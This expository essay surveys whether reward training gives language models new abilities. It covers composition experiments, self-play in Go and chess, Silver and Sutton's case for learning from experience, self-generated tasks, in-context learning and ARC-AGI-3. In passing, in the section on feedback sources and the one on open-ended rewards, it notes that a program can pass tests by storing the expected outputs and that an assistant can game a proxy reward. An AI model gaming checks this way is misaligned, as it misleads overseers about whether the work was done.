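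In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a tape if it contains a given sequence of colours. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average chance of success was probably below one in 4,000. As we would expect at such a low success rate, ordinary reward training made no progress.

To solve this, the team began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of its tests that it passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress soon stalled with almost no complete solutions. The team then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more training steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. It also solved all the puzzles held out from training.

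The model may have inherited relevant ideas, because the puzzles resemble problems in the theory of computation. The researchers also helped it by designing the partial credit. But it can't have read how to write these programs, and it found out which ones worked by running its own attempts. Under the source test, that part of the skill is individually learned.

Other evidence comes from longer training. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 experiment in prolonged reward training, which extended what a model could solve on puzzles where its base model did poorly. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting had improved almost immediately, so researchers who stop training early will mostly see gains in format.

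### Putting skills together

Many hard problems are chains of easier steps, and a small improvement in each step can make a model much more likely to solve the whole problem. Wang, Li and colleagues give the example of a problem with five steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the problem 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of the time. If practice raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time. The model can now sometimes solve a problem that looked impossible, although it has only become better at things it could already do.

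Researchers studied this with invented algebra problems. They rewarded models only for single steps, then tested them on chains of two to five steps. The models learned to solve chains they had been unable to solve before, and their accuracy on a chain depended closely on their accuracy on its steps.

A model that can solve single word problems may still fail when they are linked. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, joined school mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. Their 3-billion-weight model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would be expected to solve about 68.5% of pairs (0.828²), but it solved only 35.1%. Training on single problems raised this to 39.4%, while training on single problems and then pairs raised it to 56.2%. The team continued up to chains of five, where accuracy rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. The trained model stayed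 ahead of the original even when both had 128 attempts. Training on chains of five from the start didn't work, because the model solved too few of them to learn from.

Keeping track of intermediate results therefore seems to be a separate skill, and reward training can improve it. It is less clear whether reward training can create it. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models separate functions without any examples of applying one function to the result of another. After reward training on such combinations, the models could combine functions, and the ability carried over to new settings. Yuan and colleagues regard this as a new skill.

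*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result from a similar experiment with chains of arithmetic problems. After studying worked examples with two parts, models learned through rewards to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the separate skills but had seen no combined examples didn't improve at all. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four text operations in a row. Reward training alone left their accuracy below 3%. Training on some worked examples of combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reward training then added another 10 percentage points. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models rewarded for two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed when a problem required both.

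*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. Improvement depends on whether the base model can carry out each step and whether it ever produces a complete solution when sampled. In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered every step still failed to improve if no complete solution appeared during training, but a modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start improving. If this explanation is right, the models that Yuan and colleagues trained must have produced correct combinations by chance often enough to earn some rewards.

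Once a model can combine a few steps, practice often enables it to solve longer or differently structured problems than those it practised on. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% on the chains, compared with 40% after ordinary reward training, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to write expressions with structures that hadn't appeared during practice, but some lopsided ones remained difficult.

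### When everything in the corpus is known

Much of the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows exactly what text the base models were trained on. A base model that solves a problem on its 64th attempt may have had a very similar problem in its training data.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by making all the data themselves. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on computer-generated word problems, such as calculating the number of animals in a zoo from facts about its parts. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it required, and included only problems with 2 to 10 operations in pretraining. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on problems from a chosen range of difficulty. They counted an answer as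 correct only if every step was also correct, so that lucky guesses didn't inflate the scores.

| Operations in the test problem | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of reward training on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solved nearly all | None, whatever the model practised on |
| 11–14 | Solved some | Improved after practice on problems with 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | Solved almost none | Improved after practice on problems with 11–14 operations |

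On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy with one attempt but not with 128, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found. It produced real gains, of up to 42 percentage points, only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

This explains much of the conflict between studies. Those that found no new ability mostly tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which any large corpus covers thoroughly, while those that found new abilities mostly used invented tasks that the corpus barely covers. Even the Manufactoria result fits, since partial credit helped bring the puzzles to the edge of what the model could do.

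The team also tested how much a model has to inherit before practice can help. They pretrained models on problems about one subject, plus a varying number of very simple problems about a second subject, and then had them practise on both. Practice on the second subject failed when it made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but at 1% the models learned to solve even the 20-operation problems about it.

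In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to a billion weights on records of human chess games, trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why the larger models' results with 16 attempts hardly improved and occasionally got worse.

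Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as nearly absent beforehand, but a move with a 4% probability has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. Most of these cases are probably closer to strengthening a neglected option than to finding a new one. Models that were better at predicting human moves after pretraining also scored higher after a given amount of reward training, and models pretrained on more games improved faster.

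Nearly all these experiments used small open models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's had 100 million weights, several others had between 1 and 8 billion, and the largest that Yue and colleagues tested in mathematics had 32 billion. Companies rarely release the base versions of their largest models, so outside researchers usually can't repeat the comparison on them. Leading models also get far more practice. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) report in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* that reinforcement learning for these models now uses thousands of practice environments and hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models practised on 200,000 samples. The small models showed the clearest gains after longer practice on steadily harder problems, so the largest models may have gained abilities that their base versions lacked.

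### Inheriting during post-training

Experiments on reward training compare a model before and after practice, but Hassid and colleagues show that pretraining and post-training don't correspond to the inherited and learned parts of a model's abilities. They skipped pretraining and trained models with random weights directly on millions of mathematics or programming questions with worked solutions. A 7-billion-weight model trained this way solved 43% of the 2024 AIME problems, and a 14-billion-weight model scored 51% on a test of competitive programming. Pretrained versions did better by 8 to 20 percentage points. Giving a model less than 0.1% of the usual amount of pretraining closed up to 84% of the gap.

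A model can therefore learn to solve competition problems without first reading the web. But this model learned from complete reasoning for each problem in its training data, rather than working out how to solve them by itself. Other models often write such data, so this is almost pure distillation. The experiment used no rewards, and rewards alone would have achieved nothing, because a model with random weights would never solve an AIME problem.

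The study weakens one argument for elicitation. People often conclude that a pretrained model already had an ability if a few worked examples greatly improve its performance, but when there are millions of examples, the ability may well have come from them.

### Does one success in many attempts count?

The argument for elicitation depends on saying that a base model "already had" a solution if it reaches it once in 64 or 1,024 attempts. The number of attempts has to be limited because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, picking tokens at random would eventually produce any solution. They consider up to 1,024 attempts realistic.

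The number of attempts allowed can decide the result. A model that solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time will fail all of its first 128 attempts about 73% of the time, so a researcher who stops there will probably conclude that it can't solve the problem. With 1,024 attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Qu notes that no finite number of samples can distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with a very small probability.

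It may be more useful to measure how much the reward had to narrow down the base model's possible answers. Picking one answer out of 64 takes six yes-or-no decisions, or six bits, and picking out a solution that the base model produces with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. For the 29 problems that Du and colleagues studied, the average probability was 23.5%, which corresponds to about two bits. The Manufactoria puzzles required at least 12. A program choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would need about 166 bits to get a ten-token answer right. By this measure, the base model had already done most of the narrowing in all these experiments, though considerably less in some than in others. But the measure applies to a single solution, and a model that has learned to solve new puzzles reliably has gained more than that.

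One correct answer in 64 attempts is often useless to someone using the model, because they can't tell which answer is right unless they have a way to check. A trained model that answers correctly most of the time can do something for them that the base model couldn't.

Research on animals also suggests that an ability can be both already within reach and individually learned. An ape that discovers nut-cracking by trial and error uses only movements it could make before, and it might have found the right combination on its first day. Biologists still say it learned the technique individually. Similarly, in reward training, the steps may come from the corpus, but the model's own attempts, together with the check, determine which sequences of steps become reliable. When DeepSeek-R1-Zero started rechecking its work, it was probably using a habit that people had written down, but rewarded practice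 made the habit routine.

Pass@k measures what practice added to the base model, but finding a solution in the base model does not show that people supplied it. A base model can generalise, as the network that learned clock arithmetic did, so some of the solutions it samples may follow methods that do not appear in its training data.

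## How far can a system get by practice without human examples?

Reward training for language models almost always starts from a model that has already learned from human text. In board games, researchers have tried practice without human examples, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules always determine who won.

### From human games to none

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a Go champion, started with human examples. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers trained it to imitate the moves in 100,000 games between top amateurs, then had it play against itself and learn from the results. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

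Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was not trained on human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started it with random weights, so its first moves were random. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A larger copy trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

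AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate copy for chess, for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each copy then played 100 games against a leading program:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
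| Chess | Stockfish, a 2016 champion program | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, a 2017 champion program | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to play games in parallel. Stockfish relied on features that experts had designed by hand, and it examined 70 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one design could play chess, shogi and Go, since programs built for a single game had worked well until then.

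### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network and a search procedure that improve each other:

1. The network takes a board position and gives a probability, *p*, for each possible move. It also gives a value, *v*, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.
2. The search tries out continuations from that position, 1,600 for each move of the game. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions, but also tries some it has neglected. The share of its attempts that go to each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π.
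3. The program picks a move using π and continues, playing both sides, until the game ends. The rules then give the result, *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to π and *v* moves closer to *z*. The program then plays more games with the improved network.

Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing, the training penalty for each position is

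(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

where the sum runs over all the possible moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but 60% of the search's attempts go to it. Training pushes the network's probability towards 0.6. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part of the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The second part is the same penalty used in language model pretraining, except that the target is the move the program's own search preferred rather than the token a writer used. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network's immediate guess, which gives the network something better to imitate. Training also uses the results of finished games, which keeps the process aimed at moves that win.

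Search also matters after training. The 40-day version was rated 5,185, but its network alone, playing its most probable move without looking ahead, was rated only 3,055. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of the time.

### Predicting people's moves and beating them

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human games. They used the same penalty, but gave the result less weight and set π to 1 for the move the person had played. This network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of training, and the larger version predicted 51.3%. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the player trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training.

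So a program can predict experts better and still play worse. This comparison doesn't show that human examples harm a program that goes on to practise. The match against Master is a closer test, because Master started on human games and then used the same learning algorithm. However, Master also used hand-designed features, which may have held it back.

AlphaGo Zero never trained on a human game, yet it chose the same move as a professional about half the time. It rediscovered several joseki, the corner sequences that Go players learn from teachers and books, and later came to prefer variations that professionals didn't know. AlphaZero likewise found the 12 most popular human chess openings. But these systems sometimes learned things in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, while AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in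 its training.

Training AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero without human games is about as close to the island test as anyone has come. The joseki and openings are latent solutions for these systems, even though nearly every human player inherits them. This result depends heavily on the learner. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. A single learner that can practise this much may be able to work out knowledge that no single human could in a lifetime.

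### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, but Silver and colleagues list a lot of other human help that they built in. The program had the exact rules, including which moves are legal, and used them to simulate what would follow each move. It had a scoring method that works even if a game stops early, and a network whose layout matched the grid of the board. It also used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, which AlphaZero did not use.

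People also invented Go, designed the search and the learning algorithm, based the network on ones for recognising images, and set winning as the goal. By the source test, the program inherited the problem and a general learning method, but it learned to play well on its own.

### Teaching grandmasters

If AlphaZero has learned things about chess that people haven't, people might be able to learn them too. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that corresponded to a plan of play. They kept a pattern only if it contained information absent from AlphaZero's representations of human games and they could use it to teach another AI system that lacked it. They then chose chess positions to illustrate each pattern they kept.

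Four leading grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again. All four improved. In one position, most players would capture a pawn and continue their attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

The study had four participants, so it is better evidence that people can learn these ideas than of how much the ideas help in real games. The team also notes that many of the ideas combine familiar concepts in ways that break with the usual human principles, so they aren't entirely foreign to chess culture. But the direction of teaching has reversed, since people can now inherit something a machine learned individually.

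### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think AI as a whole should learn more from practice. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. They also argue that imitation can't produce new theorems or technologies, because these lie beyond what people already know. They want agents that act over long periods, observe what happens and learn from it.

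The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This supports the paper's view that practice can produce far more material than people can. AlphaProof's practice also built on inherited knowledge, in the form of the human proofs.

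Silver and Sutton distinguish two kinds of reward. In "human prejudgement", an expert judges the agent's proposal. A "grounded" reward depends on what happens when the proposal is carried out. For example, an expert can rate a cake recipe by reading it, or somebody can bake the cake and report how it tastes. An agent that learns from the expert's ratings can't discover a recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes, because training will make such recipes rarer.

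"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives a historical example of the limits of learning from human thought. An agent trained to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent that had only the writing of the time would lack the results of those tests.

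I find the argument about ratings convincing, but Silver and Sutton go too far when they say that agents trained on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The network that learned clock arithmetic was trained only on correct answers, and it still found a method that wasn't in them. A learner can sometimes draw a conclusion from human data that no human has drawn, but it can't collect observations that are missing from the data.

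### Two companies with different plans

Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and was valued at $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Sequoia, a venture capital investor in the company, describes the goal as a "superlearner" that acquires everything from its own experience, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin) adds that the system will have no pretraining. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* forecasts a first public result in late 2027, most likely in games or simulations. Success in those settings would extend AlphaZero's results but wouldn't show that the method works on ordinary human tasks.

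Sutton started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning as it acts and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

Sutton is less opposed to inherited knowledge than this may suggest. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), an interview with both founders, he says that AlphaZero made him feel vindicated, but that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed says that any amount of pretraining is fine, and his only objection is that models stop learning afterwards. Ineffable, by contrast, plans to do without human data.

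Both founders are more hostile to synthetic data, which developers generate artificially to train models. Sutton calls it "a big mistake", since the real world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it. Javed gives the example of a drone that steers by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would have to understand the problem before they could generate good data for it, but a drone that learned by practice would not need them. When the interviewers pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to correct the simulator whenever it differs from real roads.

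### Why the world is harder than Go

Silver and Sutton concede that programs like AlphaZero never moved from simulated problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Nobody has a rule for scoring a history essay or a friendship. Even a measurable goal can encourage the wrong behavior. An assistant rewarded when a user does well in a Spanish exam may learn to coach the user for the exam and neglect conversation.

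"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests that a separate network could combine measurements to suit the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter. The user would say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it combined the measurements. This could work with little human data, but human judgement would still decide what the agent learns to do.

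Practice in the real world is also slow. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. One laboratory running hour-long experiments would need about 5,000 years to make as many attempts. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials can't be finished overnight, and they regard such delays as a possible safety benefit.

Another reason games and mathematics have been easier, according to Sutton, is that a program knows exactly what each step will lead to, so it can plan. Elsewhere, an agent would have to learn how the world responds to its actions before it could plan. In the interview, Sutton says his field has "no instances" of this, though he admits there may be an odd exception. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, a 2019 DeepMind paper cited in his own essay with Silver, describes a well-known one. Javed makes a narrower claim, that no system learns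 and plans in this way with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself.

The interviewers, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, raised what seems to me the best objection to starting from nothing. Lin said that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, but that at school he could learn what people had discovered in that time much faster than he could have discovered it himself. Javed agreed, and said that an agent's experience should include contact with human culture. An agent that starts with a language model's knowledge can also earn rewards on tasks where random attempts would almost never succeed, which was the problem OpenAI's early web agent had.

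### What can't fixed text teach?

Some things are hard to learn from any record, however large. The standard example is cause and effect. Suppose that air pressure is low on 20% of days, and that a barometer reads low on exactly those days. Storms come on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others. Someone who only watches will find a 60% chance of a storm when the needle is low. But if they push the needle down themselves on random days, the chance of a storm on those days is

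0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%,

which is the same as on any other day. The needle doesn't cause storms. A table of past readings and storms can't establish this by itself, because the figures would look the same if it did. The observer has to intervene, or know something else about how barometers work.

But a corpus contains explanations of barometers and reports of experiments in which people intervened, as well as tables of observations. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues examined how much a learner can get from such reports. They trained agents to imitate records of an expert who first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents never experimented during training, but when they could act in a new situation, they did, and they found and used causal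 links that had never occurred in the records. Language models could do something similar if the prompt included a few examples with explanations.

A fixed record can teach a learner how to experiment, but it can't supply the result of an experiment nobody has done. GPT-5 probably needed both text and its own tests to figure out how the simulated nexiom machine worked.

A record of other people's actions also lacks information about the learner itself. Javed points out that if he moved his mouth and vocal cords the same way Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a different sound. Only he can find out which movements work for him. Similarly, expert games include few of the positions that a beginner blunders into, so a program that only imitates experts gets little training in recovering from its own blunders. A program that learns through self-play reaches such positions constantly.

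### Who supplies the feedback?

When a model does practise, the feedback may still come largely from people. These are the main kinds, from the most social to the least:

| Feedback | Where the verdict comes from | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | A person's opinion of each answer | The whole judgement |
| AI judge | A model trained on human text and often on ratings | The standards it learned |
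| Tests of a program | A computer that runs the code | The tests and the expected results |
| Proof checker | Fixed rules of logic | The axioms and usually the statement to prove |
| Physical outcome | An instrument or an event | What to measure and which results are good |

Further down the table, the verdict depends less on whether anyone expected or likes the answer. A proof checker accepts a valid proof that no mathematician would have thought of, but it doesn't assess whether the theorem was worth proving. Human-written tests are less reliable because they cover only some cases, and a program can pass them by storing the expected results. An AI judge can also transmit preferences that nobody intended to teach, as the experiments on subliminal reinforcement learning showed.

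In June 2026, Rich Sutton argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate what it produces, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The lower rows suggest that something else can do the evaluating, as the checker did for AlphaProof's proofs. Sutton's argument is stronger for essays, business plans and other work that no instrument can check.

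Human feedback isn't always cultural inheritance, either. An expert who rates a recipe passes on a judgement they already had, but a person who tastes a new cake and dislikes it reports something nobody knew before the agent proposed the recipe. As Silver and Sutton put it, a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience. Under the source test, an agent that learns from the taster has found something out for itself, even though a person provided the feedback.

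### Tasks that models set themselves

People usually choose the practice problems too. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues instead had one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle involved a short program, an input and an output, and the model had to work out whichever of the three was missing. A computer ran the code to check that the puzzle made sense and the answer was right.

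The model was also rewarded for inventing puzzles of suitable difficulty. The reward for a puzzle was 1 − *s*, where *s* was the fraction of the model's attempts that solved it, except that a puzzle it never solved earned nothing. A puzzle solved in two attempts out of eight earned 0.75. This keeps practice near the limit of what the model can do, where Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reward training helped most. The model's scores rose in mathematics as well as programming, and it did better overall than similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems selected by people.

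Later projects tried subjects in which a computer can't check an answer by running it. *R-Zero* (2025) had one copy of a model set mathematics problems for another, and treated the solver's most common answer as correct. Scores improved, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. A model that practises this way can learn its own mistakes. *SPICE* (2025) dealt with this problem by taking the answers from human text. The model that set the questions could read a document from a large corpus, but the model that answered them couldn't. This worked better than inventing questions without documents.

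The "zero" in these names means less than it does in AlphaZero. AlphaZero started with random weights, while all three projects started with language models pretrained on a great deal of human writing and code. This difference is hard to remove. Random legal moves in Go still lead to a finished game with a winner, so even the worst player gets some information from every game. Random characters almost never form a working program, so a model that started by producing them would have almost nothing to learn from.

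## Does a model learn anything for itself after training?

After training, when a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed, it can still improve at a task through in-context learning, from material in its prompt. Suppose someone invents a rule for changing words and gives a model four cases:

- table → ablet5
- moon → oonm4
- garden → ardeng6
- owl → wlo3

If the user then enters "river", a capable model will answer "iverr5". The rule moves the first letter to the end and adds the number of letters. The model can't have read this rule before, because somebody has just made it up, but both parts are familiar. Moving the first letter is half of Pig Latin.

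### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Examples in a prompt may teach a model something new, or they may only indicate which familiar task the user wants done. If the prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", the model could probably classify reviews already and only needs the examples to identify the task.

In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues tested this by assigning the labels at random, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy barely fell in the 12 models they tried, though it should have fallen sharply if the models learned the task from the pairing of reviews and labels. The examples still helped, mainly by showing the models what sort of text to expect and which labels to choose from.

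In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels on the examples in the prompt, so that a model following the examples would call good reviews "negative" and score below 50% against the true labels. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, while the largest followed it and scored well below 50%. Jane Pan and colleagues found a similar split between small and large models that year, using arbitrary symbols as labels. Larger models were not much better at recognising tasks, but they were better at learning new ones, especially with more examples.

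Reversing a label takes little learning, since the model can judge the review as usual and swap the answer. Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) used a task that a model could not solve by recognising a familiar rule. They trained a network on numbers alone, and each prompt had its own hidden rule made of 20 random multipliers. With two multipliers, the rule might be 3*a* − 2*b*. The examples (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −2 are enough to work out that rule, which gives 4 for (2, 1). With 20 multipliers, 20 examples are enough. The network's predictions were about as accurate as those of least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems, so it must have been estimating the multipliers from the prompt.

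Before the test, though, the network had trained on a huge number of prompts of this kind. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different rules in a network's training data. A network trained on few rules treated every new prompt as a case of one of them, while a network trained on tens of thousands could handle rules that weren't in its training data.

### Induction heads

Researchers understand one mechanism behind in-context learning fairly well. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", which continue a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zelda Quorn, and later the name "Zelda" comes up again. The model can predict "Quorn" as follows, treating each name as one token:

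1. A language model processes text in layers and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens' lists to later ones.
2. In an early layer, one head adds to each token's list a record of the token before it. The list for "Quorn" now includes the information "preceded by Zelda".
3. When the model reaches the second "Zelda", an induction head in a later layer searches for a token with the record "preceded by Zelda". It finds "Quorn".
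4. The head copies "Quorn" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

This works even if the two names never occurred together in the corpus. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early and fairly quickly in pretraining, and that models abruptly get better at using earlier text at the same point. They measured this improvement by comparing the prediction penalty at the 500th token with the penalty at the 50th. Single-layer models showed no such jump; they can't form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two layers in succession. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes coincided.

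Copying a surname is much simpler than working out the rule for "river". Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2025 that when a prompt teaches a task by examples, larger models depend more on attention heads that encode the task as a whole than on induction heads. Many of these task-encoding heads were induction heads earlier in training.

In the story, the surname comes from the text in front of the model, and the procedure for using it comes from pretraining. The model learned this procedure because it helps predict text in which people repeat themselves, not by copying a written description of it. A character's name, for example, may appear hundreds of times in one novel and nowhere else. Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images of handwritten characters and found that in-context learning developed when the data had this kind of pattern, with many rare items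 that appeared in bursts.

So the ability to learn from a prompt develops during training, and each copy that people use starts with it. What a copy then learns may still come from someone else. The person who wrote the four word puzzles already knew the rule, so a model that infers it has learned from a teacher. The vintage model that picked up bits of Python from functions in its prompt also learned from a teacher. Under the source test, a model learns something individually only if it gets evidence from its own actions, as GPT-5 did with the nexiom machine.

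### Skill relative to what the learner started with

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score at a task says little about how well a system learns. A developer can reach almost any score by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. Leaving out some weights, the formula for a system that reaches a set standard is

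intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience all depend on how much information a solution needs, meaning the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that information that the practice examples don't provide. Priors are the share the learner had at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the learner received after that, measured on the same scale.

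If three learners reach the same standard at a game with a difficulty of 0.6, each one's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience, so prior knowledge and experience lower the score equally. The first learner had priors of 0.1 and needed 0.3 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The second had the same priors but needed 1.1 of experience, so it scores 0.5. The third needed only 0.3 of experience but began with priors of 0.9, so it also scores 0.5.

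Nobody can calculate these quantities for real tasks, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The answer also depends on what counts as the learner's starting point. If it is the end of pretraining, everything a language model learned from its corpus counts as prior knowledge. Chollet's practical solution was to design tests on which prior knowledge should help little.

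### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest of these tests, a set of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones.

The designers tried to leave out everything cultural. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and no conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and collide, or that some things pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. Except in the introductory levels,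 they also aimed to keep the chance of solving a level by random play below one in 10,000.

Some culture remains in the games and their instructions. One game gives the player three lives, an idea familiar from video games, and the models are told in English that they are playing a game and should try to win.

A model's score for each level it completes is (*h* ÷ *a*)², where *a* is the number of moves it made and *h* is the median for people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many moves as the median person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the median earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more.

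This scoring counts moves and ignores thinking. A model can reason for as long as its budget allows before pressing a key.

### How people did

The foundation paid members of the public to play in a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game. It often reports a human score of 100%, which means that at least two people finished each game. In the data for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished the easiest game, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

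The median that models have to match is also higher than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models scored 0.5% or less. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at 160 recorded games from that spring and the models' reasoning. The models often noticed correctly what a single action did but built a false picture of the whole game around it. They also gave up correct ideas and kept wrong ones.

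These are later scores on games that the foundation keeps private. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
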